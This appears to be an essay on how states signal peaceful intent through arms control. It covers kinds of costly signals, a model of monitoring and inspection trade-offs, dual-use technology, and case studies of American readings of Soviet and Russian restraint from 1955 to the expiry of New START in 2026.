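Even when lying carries no penalty, negotiators' statements about several issues can convey information where statements about only one would convey none. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) builds on this result, which Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed earlier. A state asked only about its bombers can always exaggerate how much it needs them, but if it has to choose between keeping its bombers and keeping its submarines, it can't exaggerate its need for both.

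A signature shows that the current government will make the promise in public, and ratification shows that the promise has support beyond that government. The two can come decades apart, as when the United States signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 and ratified it in 1975. A failure to ratify may have little to do with aggressive plans. The United States never ratified the SALT II treaty on strategic weapons, and senators debating it argued mainly about whether they could detect Soviet cheating. Their reluctance was evidence that they distrusted Moscow, and a security-seeking country could have been just as reluctant.

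Accepting inspection is stronger evidence of intent, because the state exposes its secrets and makes its own cheating harder. Compliance provides evidence more slowly, and only if someone would have noticed a violation.

### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists usually explain a signal's credibility by what the sender gives up or puts at risk. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two methods. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of voters. Reiter (2025), in the introductory chapter *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s.

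Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these methods differ in two respects: when the state pays, and whether the cost depends on what it does later. Combining the two gives four kinds of cost:

| | Cost is the same whatever the state does later | Cost depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Paid later | Installment cost | Tied hands |

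North Korea sent a sunk-cost signal in May 2018, when it blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site in front of foreign journalists. It had lost the tunnels whether or not it later kept its word. The loss was modest, though, and satellite photographs showed repair work at the site in 2022.

The 2015 nuclear agreement set a penalty for Iran if it broke its commitments. Any of the other parties could then bring back United Nations sanctions, and Russia and China could not veto them. Britain, France and Germany used this provision in 2025. It was supposed to impose no penalty on Iran if Iran kept to the agreement.

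The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, imposes installment costs by requiring members to destroy their stockpiles at their own expense. The United States finished only in 2023. A state can stop paying installments, so Quek argues that this kind of signal may need the support of tied hands. The convention provides some of that support by sending inspectors to watch the destruction.

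A reducible cost is one that a state has already paid but can recover by doing what it promised. Suppose a government converts a missile factory to make farm machinery. It pays for the conversion now and earns the money back by selling the machinery, but only if it doesn't go back to making missiles.

Quek tested all four in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat had cost X either 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 to 6:

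| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low costs made a threat more believable only when X could recover them. High costs helped in every row, although for installments the gain over a costless threat was small enough to be due to chance. The wording also seems to have mattered a good deal, since the four costless threats were the same in substance but their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45.

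Elites may respond similarly. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found that sunk costs and tied hands both affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged a country's resolve. But these experiments concern threats, whereas a peaceful state has to show what it wants rather than how hard it will fight.

A high cost is not enough for that purpose. In Kydd's game, security-seeking and greedy states expect the same reward from being trusted, so burning money would not separate them, because either both would find it worthwhile or neither would. The signal sent by scrapping a weapon depends on how badly an aggressor would miss it, not on what it cost to build.

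### If inspectors could catch all cheating

Coe and Vaynman question whether arms control needs signals of intent. A state can show whether it is arming by letting the other side inspect it. Inspections can therefore reduce the fear of secret cheating, which most theories assume is why states hesitate to sign. If monitoring caught every violation at once, the other side could respond immediately, and it would not matter whether the state was greedy. Greedy states could sign too, so signing would not be evidence of a state's intent.

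Coe and Vaynman set out this argument in a model with two states. One may try to arm in secret, and the other watches. The watching state offers a better settlement of their disputes in return for restraint, and withdraws it if it discovers cheating. A deal without inspections is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The discount factor: the value today of a gain of 1 that arrives one period later |
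| λ | The chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapons |
| τ | The chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded |
| S | The surplus: what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war |
| k | What one period of secret effort costs the cheater |
| W | What the cheater can expect from then on if it gets the weapons |
| V | What it can expect from then on if the deal collapses before it gets them |

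The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of gaining W − V, discounted by one period, minus the cost of trying. The left side is the most the cheater can lose. The watching state can give up as much as S to reward restraint. It stops if it detects the attempt to cheat before it succeeds, or once it succeeds, because new weapons soon become obvious.

Suppose a period is a year, δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, k is 0.1, W − V is 5 and S is 1. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.35. The possible loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.09 + 0.81τ. The loss is at least as large as the temptation if τ is about 0.32 or more. Spies and satellites that would catch a cheater one year in three are therefore enough to deter cheating, even though the cheater has much to gain.

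The task becomes much harder if the secret effort is even slightly more likely to succeed. If its chance of success each year is 15 percent instead of 10, τ has to be at least 0.58. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring in a country with advanced nuclear technology. They also expect a limit of a hundred warheads to need less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less when the other side is already allowed a hundred.

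The condition still depends partly on intentions, because a greedy state probably puts a higher value on being armed. If W − V is 7 for a greedy state and 5 for a security-seeking one, deterring the greedy state requires a τ of 0.54. Monitoring better than that deters both from cheating, so other states can't infer motives from a clean record. If τ is only 0.4, monitoring deters the security-seeking state but not the greedy one, so the record helps distinguish them.

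With τ at 0.4, a cheater has a 54 percent chance of having neither succeeded nor been detected after one year, and a 16 percent chance after three. If trust started at one third and every greedy state cheated, three clean years would raise it to 76 percent. If half of all greedy states preferred to comply and wait for a better moment, three clean years would raise it only to 46 percent, and it could never exceed 50 percent. Observers who want security should prefer the stronger monitoring even though they would learn less from it.

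Coe and Vaynman argue that, with perfect monitoring, a deal is possible even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. The slow side would be no worse off with a deal, because without one its rival would arm anyway. This argument applies to a promise not to build new weapons. A state that has to scrap weapons it already owns may end up weaker than it would have been without the agreement, and detecting a violation helps little if the state cannot rebuild in time.

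### The transparency-security trade-off

States make far fewer agreements than these benefits of inspection would suggest. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors looking for banned missiles may also learn how a base is guarded, how few shells are in the depot or which officers are unhappy. Inspection raises τ, but it can also improve the inspecting side's prospects in a war or an arms race, and so tempt it to start one.

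The example above shows how this can ruin a deal. The disputed issues are worth 1 a year to the two states together, or 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. An arms race would leave the inspecting state with 7 and the inspected state with 2, and waste the remaining 1. If the inspected state had newly armed, it could expect 7.

The inspecting state will stay in the deal only if it gets at least as much as it could by exploiting what its inspectors have found. The inspected state needs about 2.4 to stay, because it could instead expel the inspectors and start arming, which would give it a 10 percent chance of getting 7 and a 90 percent chance of getting 2. If the two minimums add up to more than 10, no division will satisfy both states.

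| What inspectors learn besides compliance | Inspecting state gets from an arms race or war | Inspected state gets | Detection needed (τ) | The two states need in total | Deal possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 7 | 2 | 0.32 | 9.4 | Yes |
| Some weaknesses | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 9.9 | Yes, barely |
| Serious weaknesses | 8 | 1 | 0.43 | 10.4 | No |

Better inspection doesn't help in the case in the last row, because a state may be willing to give up the weapons and still be right to keep inspectors out.

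### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under United Nations inspection. It hid parts of its programs for years, and outsiders discovered much of this only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end programs that no longer existed.

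Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam blocked inspectors to protect himself. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact the plotters. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office ran his bodyguard. Almost every visit Iraq blocked involved sites like these, and captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

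Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might simply be afraid. Koblentz found no evidence for the more familiar explanation, that Iraq wanted Iran to believe it still had the weapons, and a good deal against it.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections if those inspections had not threatened the regime. That goes too far, because Iraq planned to restart its weapons programs once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have stopped it. The officials who distrusted Saddam were less wrong about his intentions than about his weapons. His refusals were poor evidence of either, because he would have refused anyway out of fear for his life.

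### Britain, France and the inspection of armies

Between the world wars, the naval treaties worked without inspections because nobody could hide a half-built battleship. But an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so France insisted on inspection before it would limit land or air forces. Supervising Germany's disarmament after 1919 had convinced both the French and the British that inspection could work.

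Britain refused to be inspected because inspections would have revealed its military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack under the Locarno treaty, and British ministers feared that French inspectors who saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" would realize the guarantee was worth very little. The United States similarly worried about what Japanese inspectors might discover in the Philippines.

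A French official who took the British refusal as a sign of aggressive plans would have been wrong, because Britain was hiding weakness. Coe and Vaynman also found little sign, in the conference transcripts and internal British and American papers they examined, that the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons determined which arms the powers limited. Diplomats argued about the distinction a great deal, but what they could verify seems to have mattered more.

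### The superpowers

American officials recognized the trade-off by 1951, when a CIA estimate noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal its forces but would also reveal more American secrets. The estimate recommended limiting inspections. A Soviet proposal at the United Nations made much the same point in 1959. Moscow usually objected to inspection as espionage, but that year it accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica, where it had few secrets to protect. This suggests that it was weighing the risks of inspection rather than rejecting all inspections.

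In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defenses at their current numbers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. Apart from the inspections, it had reason to object because the freeze would have kept it behind in numbers. American officials privately decided that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in American factories either. By the time of the SALT I agreements in 1972, satellite images could be used to count missile silos and submarines, and the United States had dropped its demand for inspections. The agreement on offensive weapons limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could see the launchers. The later INF Treaty included inspections, after negotiators had narrowed them enough for both sides to tolerate.

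Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. The superpowers also competed for other reasons, and the failed freeze shows how hard it is to isolate one obstacle.

### What a refusal of inspection reveals

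Refusing a proposal with intrusive inspections is weak evidence of greed because fearful states refuse too. In the earlier example of a limit without inspections, a refusal cut an observer's trust from 33 percent to 7 percent. Suppose the proposal now includes intrusive inspections, and 60 percent of security-seeking states refuse to protect their secrets, along with 90 percent of greedy states. A refusal then lowers trust from 33 percent to only 25 percent.

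Accepting inspections is more informative, raising trust to 67 percent. But the observer still has to consider whether the state had little to lose by accepting. A state with strong defenses and few secrets risks little by admitting inspectors, whatever its aims. A greedy state that has not yet started building the weapons also risks little, because inspectors would find nothing.

The United States has turned down inspections for reasons other than cheating. In 1991, after learning of the enormous Soviet biological weapons program, it opposed stronger monitoring for the Biological Weapons Convention. It did so mainly to protect its own biodefense work, according to a history of the Soviet program that Coe and Vaynman cite. A Russian observer could have used this refusal to accuse Washington of running a biological weapons program, as Moscow had.

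An observer can learn more about a state's intent by offering inspections that are easier to accept. For example, a neutral inspectorate could visit every site but report only whether the state was complying. A state would have a weaker excuse for refusing such inspections. This depends on the inspectors staying neutral, and the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq gave other governments reason to doubt that they would.

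Another option is to inspect only sites that hold few secrets. The 2015 agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but did not give inspectors easy access to military bases, where Iran had reportedly tested the kind of explosives needed for a nuclear bomb. Critics saw this as a loophole. Coe and Vaynman replied that visits could have given the United States targets for a future attack, and that imperfect monitoring can be enough. Iran's fear of such an attack was realistic, since the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

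### Dual-use technology

The technology partly determines how much inspectors have to see and how much else they will learn. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology. They ask how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which is different from distinguishing attack from defense. They also ask how integrated the technology is, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

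If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is everywhere, looking closely exposes much more than the weapons in the agreement. An inspector who visits a commercial drone factory to check for armed drones may learn how the country would mass-produce drones in wartime, and may pick up trade secrets too. The combinations give four situations:

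| | Used for a few purposes | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognize | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits with little or no inspection: warships, aircraft |
| Military use is hard to recognize | Limits with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, most drones, satellites since 1970 |

States can agree to limit a technology even if it is dual-use, as they have with nuclear technology. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need close access. But nuclear facilities are few and mostly separate from the rest of the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about anything else.

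Space technology moved from the best situation for arms control to the worst. In the 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could tell what Soviet ones were for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, therefore needed no special inspections of satellites. In the 1970s both superpowers developed spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair it or to wreck it. Armies and businesses also came to depend on satellites for much more. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American space shuttle in the ban. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that.

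Vaynman and Volpe offer another explanation for the success of missile limits in the 1970s. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so a limit on one would have meant inspecting the other. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centers, so American analysts could tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The two explanations are largely compatible, since satellites could count silos only after the Soviets had built them.

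The study covers 24 technologies in 29 historical episodes and rates 23 of them as strongly supporting the theory. The researchers did the classifying themselves, and only two episodes fall in the group with the best prospects. The success rate is therefore less impressive than it looks, particularly since many of the agreements in the table's upper right were easy to monitor simply because the weapons were large.

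The theory still helps interpret a refusal to allow inspections. Inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant would learn fairly little beyond what they came to check, so a government that shuts them out gives its rivals good reason to worry. A government that keeps inspectors out of its drone factories could have many innocent reasons, so its rivals should hardly change their opinion of it.

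## How governments read Soviet and Russian restraint

Between 1955 and 1990 the Soviet Union cut its army, signed treaties and accepted terms it had long resisted. American officials recorded in detail what they thought each step meant, so historians can check whether they changed their minds about the Soviet Union when it gave up something an aggressor would have wanted to keep. They usually changed their minds late, and they often accepted that an offer was sincere without trusting the Soviet Union any more than before.

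### Nine signals in the American archives

Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, a doctoral dissertation, studied nine attempts by Soviet leaders after Stalin to reassure the United States. Three were offers to limit nuclear arms, three were unilateral troop cuts, and three were agreements to ease tension. Bowen deliberately chose signals that existing theory would expect to succeed. For each one, Bowen used Soviet records and later histories to establish that Soviet leaders meant it, then followed the arguments among the president and two senior advisers through minutes, memos and letters. The outcome was whether those officials came to believe the offer was genuine:

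| Soviet signal | Kind | Did American leaders believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament proposal, May 1955 | Arms control | No |
| Austrian State Treaty, 1955 | Easing tension | No |
| Cut of 1.2 million troops, 1956 | Troop cut | No |
| Cut of 1.2 million troops, 1960 | Troop cut | Yes |
| SALT I, 1972 | Arms control | Yes |
| Basic Principles Agreement, 1972 | Easing tension | No |
| Helsinki Accords, 1975 | Easing tension | Yes |
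| SALT II, 1979 | Arms control | Yes |
| Cut of 500,000 troops, 1988 | Troop cut | Yes |

The cuts of 1956 and 1960 were equally large, so the size of a concession doesn't explain this pattern. Bowen argues that American officials asked who would suffer if the concession failed, since a dictator can often make the population suffer instead of him. Officials trusted a concession when the Soviet leader had angered generals, security chiefs or party hardliners whose support he needed, because that put his own position at risk. They didn't trust it if they thought weakness at home had forced him to make it. If he seemed to have risked too much, they worried that someone would overthrow him and reverse the policy.

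The Helsinki Accords fit this explanation well. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, initially cared so little about the talks that he said of the text, "they can write it in Swahili for all I care". Soviet leaders wanted recognition of Europe's postwar borders, and to get it they accepted commitments on human rights and the free movement of people and information, although the KGB feared these would cause unrest at home. Kissinger had doubted that the Soviets would accept such commitments, and when they did, he became convinced that they were serious about keeping the existing borders.

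### Khrushchev's troop cuts

In May 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced a cut of 1.2 million troops, on top of 640,000 the year before. By the logic of Kydd's game, this should have impressed Washington. American planners credited the Soviet army with 175 divisions ready for combat and another 125 within a month of mobilization, and thought only nuclear weapons kept it from overrunning Western Europe. That January, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had said that the Soviet system had its greatest advantages in manpower.

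But American officials explained the cut in other ways. Dulles thought the Soviets needed the men on farms and in factories, and hoped to undermine support for West German rearmament. President Dwight Eisenhower said the Soviets were only copying his policy of relying on nuclear weapons and fewer troops. Nobody in Washington knew how large the Soviet military was, so nobody could tell how much of the cut was real. Dulles also pointed out that trained reservists could quickly return to their units. An intelligence estimate that August predicted that Soviet forces would become more effective.

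Some of this suspicion was reasonable. Khrushchev had told the Danish prime minister in March that unilateral cuts would "loosen up NATO", a result that a greedy state would also have wanted. In November the Soviet Union used some of its many remaining troops to crush an uprising in Hungary.

The cut Khrushchev announced in January 1960 included 250,000 officers and would have left about 2.4 million people in the armed forces, down from 5.7 million in 1955. This time Allen Dulles, the CIA director and John Foster's brother, largely accepted the figures. He told the National Security Council that Khrushchev's speech seemed to rule out general war as a deliberate Soviet policy. Over the next year, American intelligence saw the army shrink from 175 divisions to about 140, at least half of them below full strength.

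Even so, American views of Soviet aims barely changed. Eisenhower's advisers soon went back to worrying about missiles and inspections, and in April Defense Secretary Thomas Gates wrote that he saw no change in Soviet objectives in Germany. In May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane gathering information about their missiles, and a planned summit collapsed. Khrushchev suspended the troop cut in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis.

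Bowen attributes the different American reactions in 1956 and 1960 to political risk, because by 1960 Khrushchev was openly defying his officers. The evidence for this explanation is thin. The Americans already had some sign of the risk he was taking in April 1956, when he told Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, that "the Soviet government would handle its generals". Allen Dulles attributed the 1960 cut to Khrushchev's faith in missiles and the needs of the civilian economy. In 1956 his brother, John Foster Dulles, had offered much the same economic explanation as a reason for disbelief.

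Montgomery's *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* uses Khrushchev's two troop cuts as one of its cases. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons doesn't need a huge army to be safe, so if a strong defense makes small concessions uninformative, neither cut could prove much about Soviet intentions. Khrushchev himself justified the cuts to his colleagues by saying that missiles would protect the country.

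Khrushchev had only four operational intercontinental missiles. American intelligence expected him to have between 140 and 200 by 1961, so it underestimated the risk he was taking by showing restraint. His boasts about his missiles encouraged this mistake. A leader who exaggerates his strength to deter an attack also makes his restraint look less risky than it is.

### SALT I and SALT II

The 1972 agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), reached alongside the ABM Treaty, froze the number of missile launchers. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, against 1,054 for the United States. Both could still add warheads to their missiles, so the freeze did little to reduce either side's ability to attack, and a greedy Soviet Union would have lost little by accepting it. In Kydd's terms, President Richard Nixon and Kissinger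 read too much into the agreement when they concluded that Soviet intentions were benign. They reached that conclusion partly because they saw the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, using up political capital to overcome his military and hardliners.

Moscow had as much trouble reading American restraint. Senator Stuart Symington complained in 1972 that the Nixon administration was using the talks to "sandbag the Congress" into extra arms spending. Perkovich explains in *No Losers* that American presidents often buy support for a treaty by promising money for weapons it doesn't limit. A foreign observer then sees a government accept restraint in one area while building up its weapons in another.

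SALT II, signed in June 1979, required more restraint. Its equal ceiling for both sides would have meant scrapping about 250 Soviet missiles and bombers, and the Soviets agreed not to encrypt data relevant to the treaty. They would still have had more than 2,000 launchers and bombers, so even an aggressive Soviet Union would have lost only a modest part of its force. The political risk was more visible. Kissinger had noticed during earlier talks at Vladivostok that only Brezhnev could overrule the Soviet military, and President Jimmy Carter's administration came to believe that Brezhnev was risking his standing for the agreement.

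Carter's advisers still disagreed about what else the Soviet Union wanted. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought the United States should judge SALT separately from Soviet conduct elsewhere. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, felt it vindicated his view that Moscow was expansionist. Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. Brezhnev may have sincerely wanted to limit missiles, but the Americans could infer little from that about his plans for Afghanistan. This is the problem Yoder described with signals between states that have several disputes.

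### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, went much further. Under the INF Treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

In 1981, President Ronald Reagan proposed eliminating these missiles completely. According to Perkovich, Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle persuaded him to do so partly because Congress was more willing to fund new weapons if the administration appeared to want arms control. Six years later, to general surprise, Gorbachev's government accepted. A government that accepts terms the other side wrote without much hope of agreement gives better evidence of its intent than one that accepts terms that suit it.

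But the treaty was only moderately good evidence. It also removed American Pershing II missiles from West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory in minutes. Critics complained that it left Soviet superiority in conventional forces untouched and took away weapons that had helped deter an invasion. An aggressor hoping to win a conventional war in Europe might have signed for that reason.

The troop cut that Gorbachev announced at the United Nations on December 7, 1988, was harder to explain away. The Soviet Union would reduce its forces by 500,000 troops in two years without asking for anything in return. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and Soviet forces there would lose 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. Gorbachev also promised to withdraw units trained in assault river crossings, which an army needs far more for invasion than for defense.

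American officials had thought Gorbachev unwilling or unable to make such cuts. The Soviet military objected, and the chief of its general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, stepped down at the time of the speech. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted that the offer was genuine. Bowen finds that they still didn't change their assessment of Soviet intentions, largely because they feared that Gorbachev had exposed himself to a coup.

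A bigger concession can reassure less if it makes a coup more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small cut makes the United States 60 percent confident that Gorbachev is security-seeking and leaves a 5 percent chance that greedy hardliners will overthrow him. A large cut raises that confidence to 85 percent but the chance of a coup to 40 percent. The United States would then have a 57 percent chance of facing a security-seeking government after the small cut and only 51 percent after the large one. The fear of a coup was realistic, since hardliners did try to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and Akhromeyev supported them.

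### The CFE Treaty as a test

Talks on a treaty limiting conventional armed forces in Europe (CFE) opened in Vienna in March 1989. Two months later, Kim Holmes of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute, urged Congress to treat the talks as a "litmus test" of Gorbachev's intentions. In his testimony, *Balancing the Risks and Opportunities of Arms Control in Europe* (Holmes, 1989), he calculated that limiting each side to 20,000 tanks would eliminate 37,300 from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and 2,224 from NATO. The Pact would then need three to four times as long to gather enough forces for an attack.

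Holmes was wary of trusting Gorbachev before the cuts took place. He noted that 75 percent of West Germans already saw no Soviet military threat, while Soviet factories were building more than 3,500 tanks a year. He said no Soviet forces had yet left, but the first tanks had begun leaving Hungary three weeks earlier.

Holmes also said that if Gorbachev was willing to make the cuts, it was because he had already decided, for economic or other reasons, that a smaller army would suit him better. That weakens the litmus test, because if a greedy leader with a failing economy would have made the same cuts, they wouldn't prove peaceful intent. The cuts would still have protected NATO, because an army without enough tanks can't launch a surprise attack, whatever its leaders want.

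The CFE Treaty revealed little new by the time both alliances signed it in November 1990. Communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, Germany had reunited, and Soviet troops were already going home. The signatories declared on the same day that they were "no longer adversaries". The Soviet army had also moved thousands of tanks east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. It could have brought them back, but only slowly and in view of Western satellites.

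### What persuaded American leaders

Kydd uses the end of the Cold War to illustrate his model. In his account, the Soviet Union sent costly signals by signing the INF Treaty, withdrawing from Afghanistan, cutting its conventional forces and finally giving up control of Eastern Europe, and Western trust rose as these signals accumulated.

Montgomery's argument also fits the period, because Gorbachev's concessions were very large. Bowen's fits too, because the concessions put Gorbachev in political danger. In 1988 and 1989, the loss to a potential aggressor, the size of the concessions and the risk to the leader increased together, so we can't tell from this period which of them mattered most.

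The earlier cases have a different problem. Three of the four signals that American leaders disbelieved came in 1955 and 1956, when John Foster Dulles was secretary of state and tended to explain Soviet concessions as signs of weakness. American intelligence was also much poorer then than in 1972, when satellites could count missile silos. With only nine cases, it is hard to separate the effect of political risk from the effects of Dulles's suspicion and poor intelligence. The fourth disbelieved signal, the Basic Principles Agreement, is evidence against Bowen's theory. Bowen concedes that the Nixon administration almost completely discounted this pledge of restraint, even though Soviet leaders had taken a political risk to offer it.

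The better-supported finding is that leaders can believe a rival's offer without trusting the rival, as American leaders did with Soviet offers in both 1960 and 1988. Bowen's evidence covers only one democracy judging one autocracy in peacetime, so other pairs of rivals may behave differently.

### Whether agreements only follow better relations

Skeptics think that looking for signals in arms control gets cause and effect backward. The strategist Colin Gray joked, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" Keith Payne quotes the line approvingly in his foreword to a study by Dodge, published by the National Institute for Public Policy in August 2026. Dodge maintains that negotiations cannot by themselves improve relations. On this view, states won't give up weapons they need while relations are hostile and have little reason to keep them once relations are friendly. Perkovich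 replies that restraint and better relations reinforce each other, and that an agreement can help create the political conditions for the next one.

Many cases fit the skeptics' view. The CFE Treaty came after the political settlement in Europe. The United States and Russia were on good terms in 2002 when they signed the Moscow Treaty, which reduced their nuclear forces. Khrushchev's cuts, made while relations were bad, produced no lasting improvement.

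SALT I is evidence against the strong claim that arms control must fail between hostile states. Nixon signed it in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbors, where Soviet ships were unloading supplies. But SALT I doesn't show that arms control improves relations for long, since US-Soviet relations had deteriorated badly by the end of the 1970s.

The INF Treaty and the 1988 troop cut are the most useful cases because both came before the Soviet Union gave up control of Eastern Europe. Skeptics can answer that Gorbachev's new aims came first and produced both the concessions and the better relations. That is probably right, but it is compatible with Kydd's signaling argument, because a concession can show observers that a rival's aims have changed without having caused the change.

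The months after Gorbachev's speech are harder for Kydd to explain. From December 1988 until the autumn of 1989, American leaders saw major military concessions but no revolutions in Eastern Europe. If the concessions had been enough, trust should have risen sharply then. Instead, Bush ordered a long policy review, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television in January that the Cold War was not over. In Bowen's account, Bush began to change his view of Soviet intentions only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, a month after the Berlin Wall opened. Gorbachev's refusal to use force in Eastern Europe had probably influenced him more than the tank cuts.

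West German opinion had shifted well before that, a split like the one in the survey experiments on the Iran agreement.

### Whether the Cold War was a security dilemma

Bowen calls the American disbelief of 1955 and 1956 "incorrect", which assumes that Soviet leaders sincerely wanted to show defensive intentions. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) asked whether fear drove the two superpowers. Their behavior alone can't show this, but if fear did drive them, their archives should show governments that were preoccupied with defense, regretted the rivalry, and failed to settle it mainly because each feared that the other would exploit its concessions.

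Even good archives can leave it unclear whether a state acted from insecurity or greed, because the answer can change when historians ask why it pursued a particular goal. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union, which makes the crisis look like a security dilemma. Later research suggested that he also wanted to pressure the Western position in West Berlin, which sounds like greed. But Jervis thought Khrushchev's goals in Berlin were mainly defensive and included a West Germany without nuclear weapons and a more secure East German government.

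Jervis also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for security, but no available arrangement would make both secure. For example, each superpower might have felt threatened by the mere existence of the other's social system. In that case, better signals would have achieved little, because neither side's fear came from misreading the other's intentions.

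The harm done by disbelieving Khrushchev depends on which kind of conflict it was. If it was an ordinary security dilemma, Washington missed a chance to end the arms race decades early. If the Soviet Union was greedy, or the dilemma was a deep one, the disbelief did much less harm. The records of 1956 don't show which it was, since either a frightened or an ambitious Soviet leader could have hoped that a smaller army would weaken NATO.

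### New START and its expiry

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but said Russia would respect the numerical limits. He said the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bases, and he objected to admitting American inspectors to them. Even a security-seeking state might close its bases to inspectors during a war, so the suspension was weak evidence of greed, far weaker than the invasion of Ukraine a year earlier.

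In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer included no inspections, and Russia would have given up little, because the United States had more spare warheads that it could load onto existing missiles. A greedy Russia could therefore have made the offer as readily as a peaceful one. President Donald Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally accepted it, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

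Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked, in the arms control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant found little sign of talks. Its article *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

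Russian officials have treated the American refusal as evidence of bad intent. In *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, a July 2026 report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Gennady Gatilov, the ambassador to the UN in Geneva, blamed Washington's readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", presumably the spare warheads. His inference is weak, because if the United States was worried about China's growing arsenal, it would have wanted to keep that option whatever it intended toward Russia. American skeptics draw a similarly weak inference about Russia. Dodge cites Russia's 2023 suspension of New START as part of a pattern in which adversaries ignore treaties that become inconvenient, but a frightened state may also find a treaty inconvenient.

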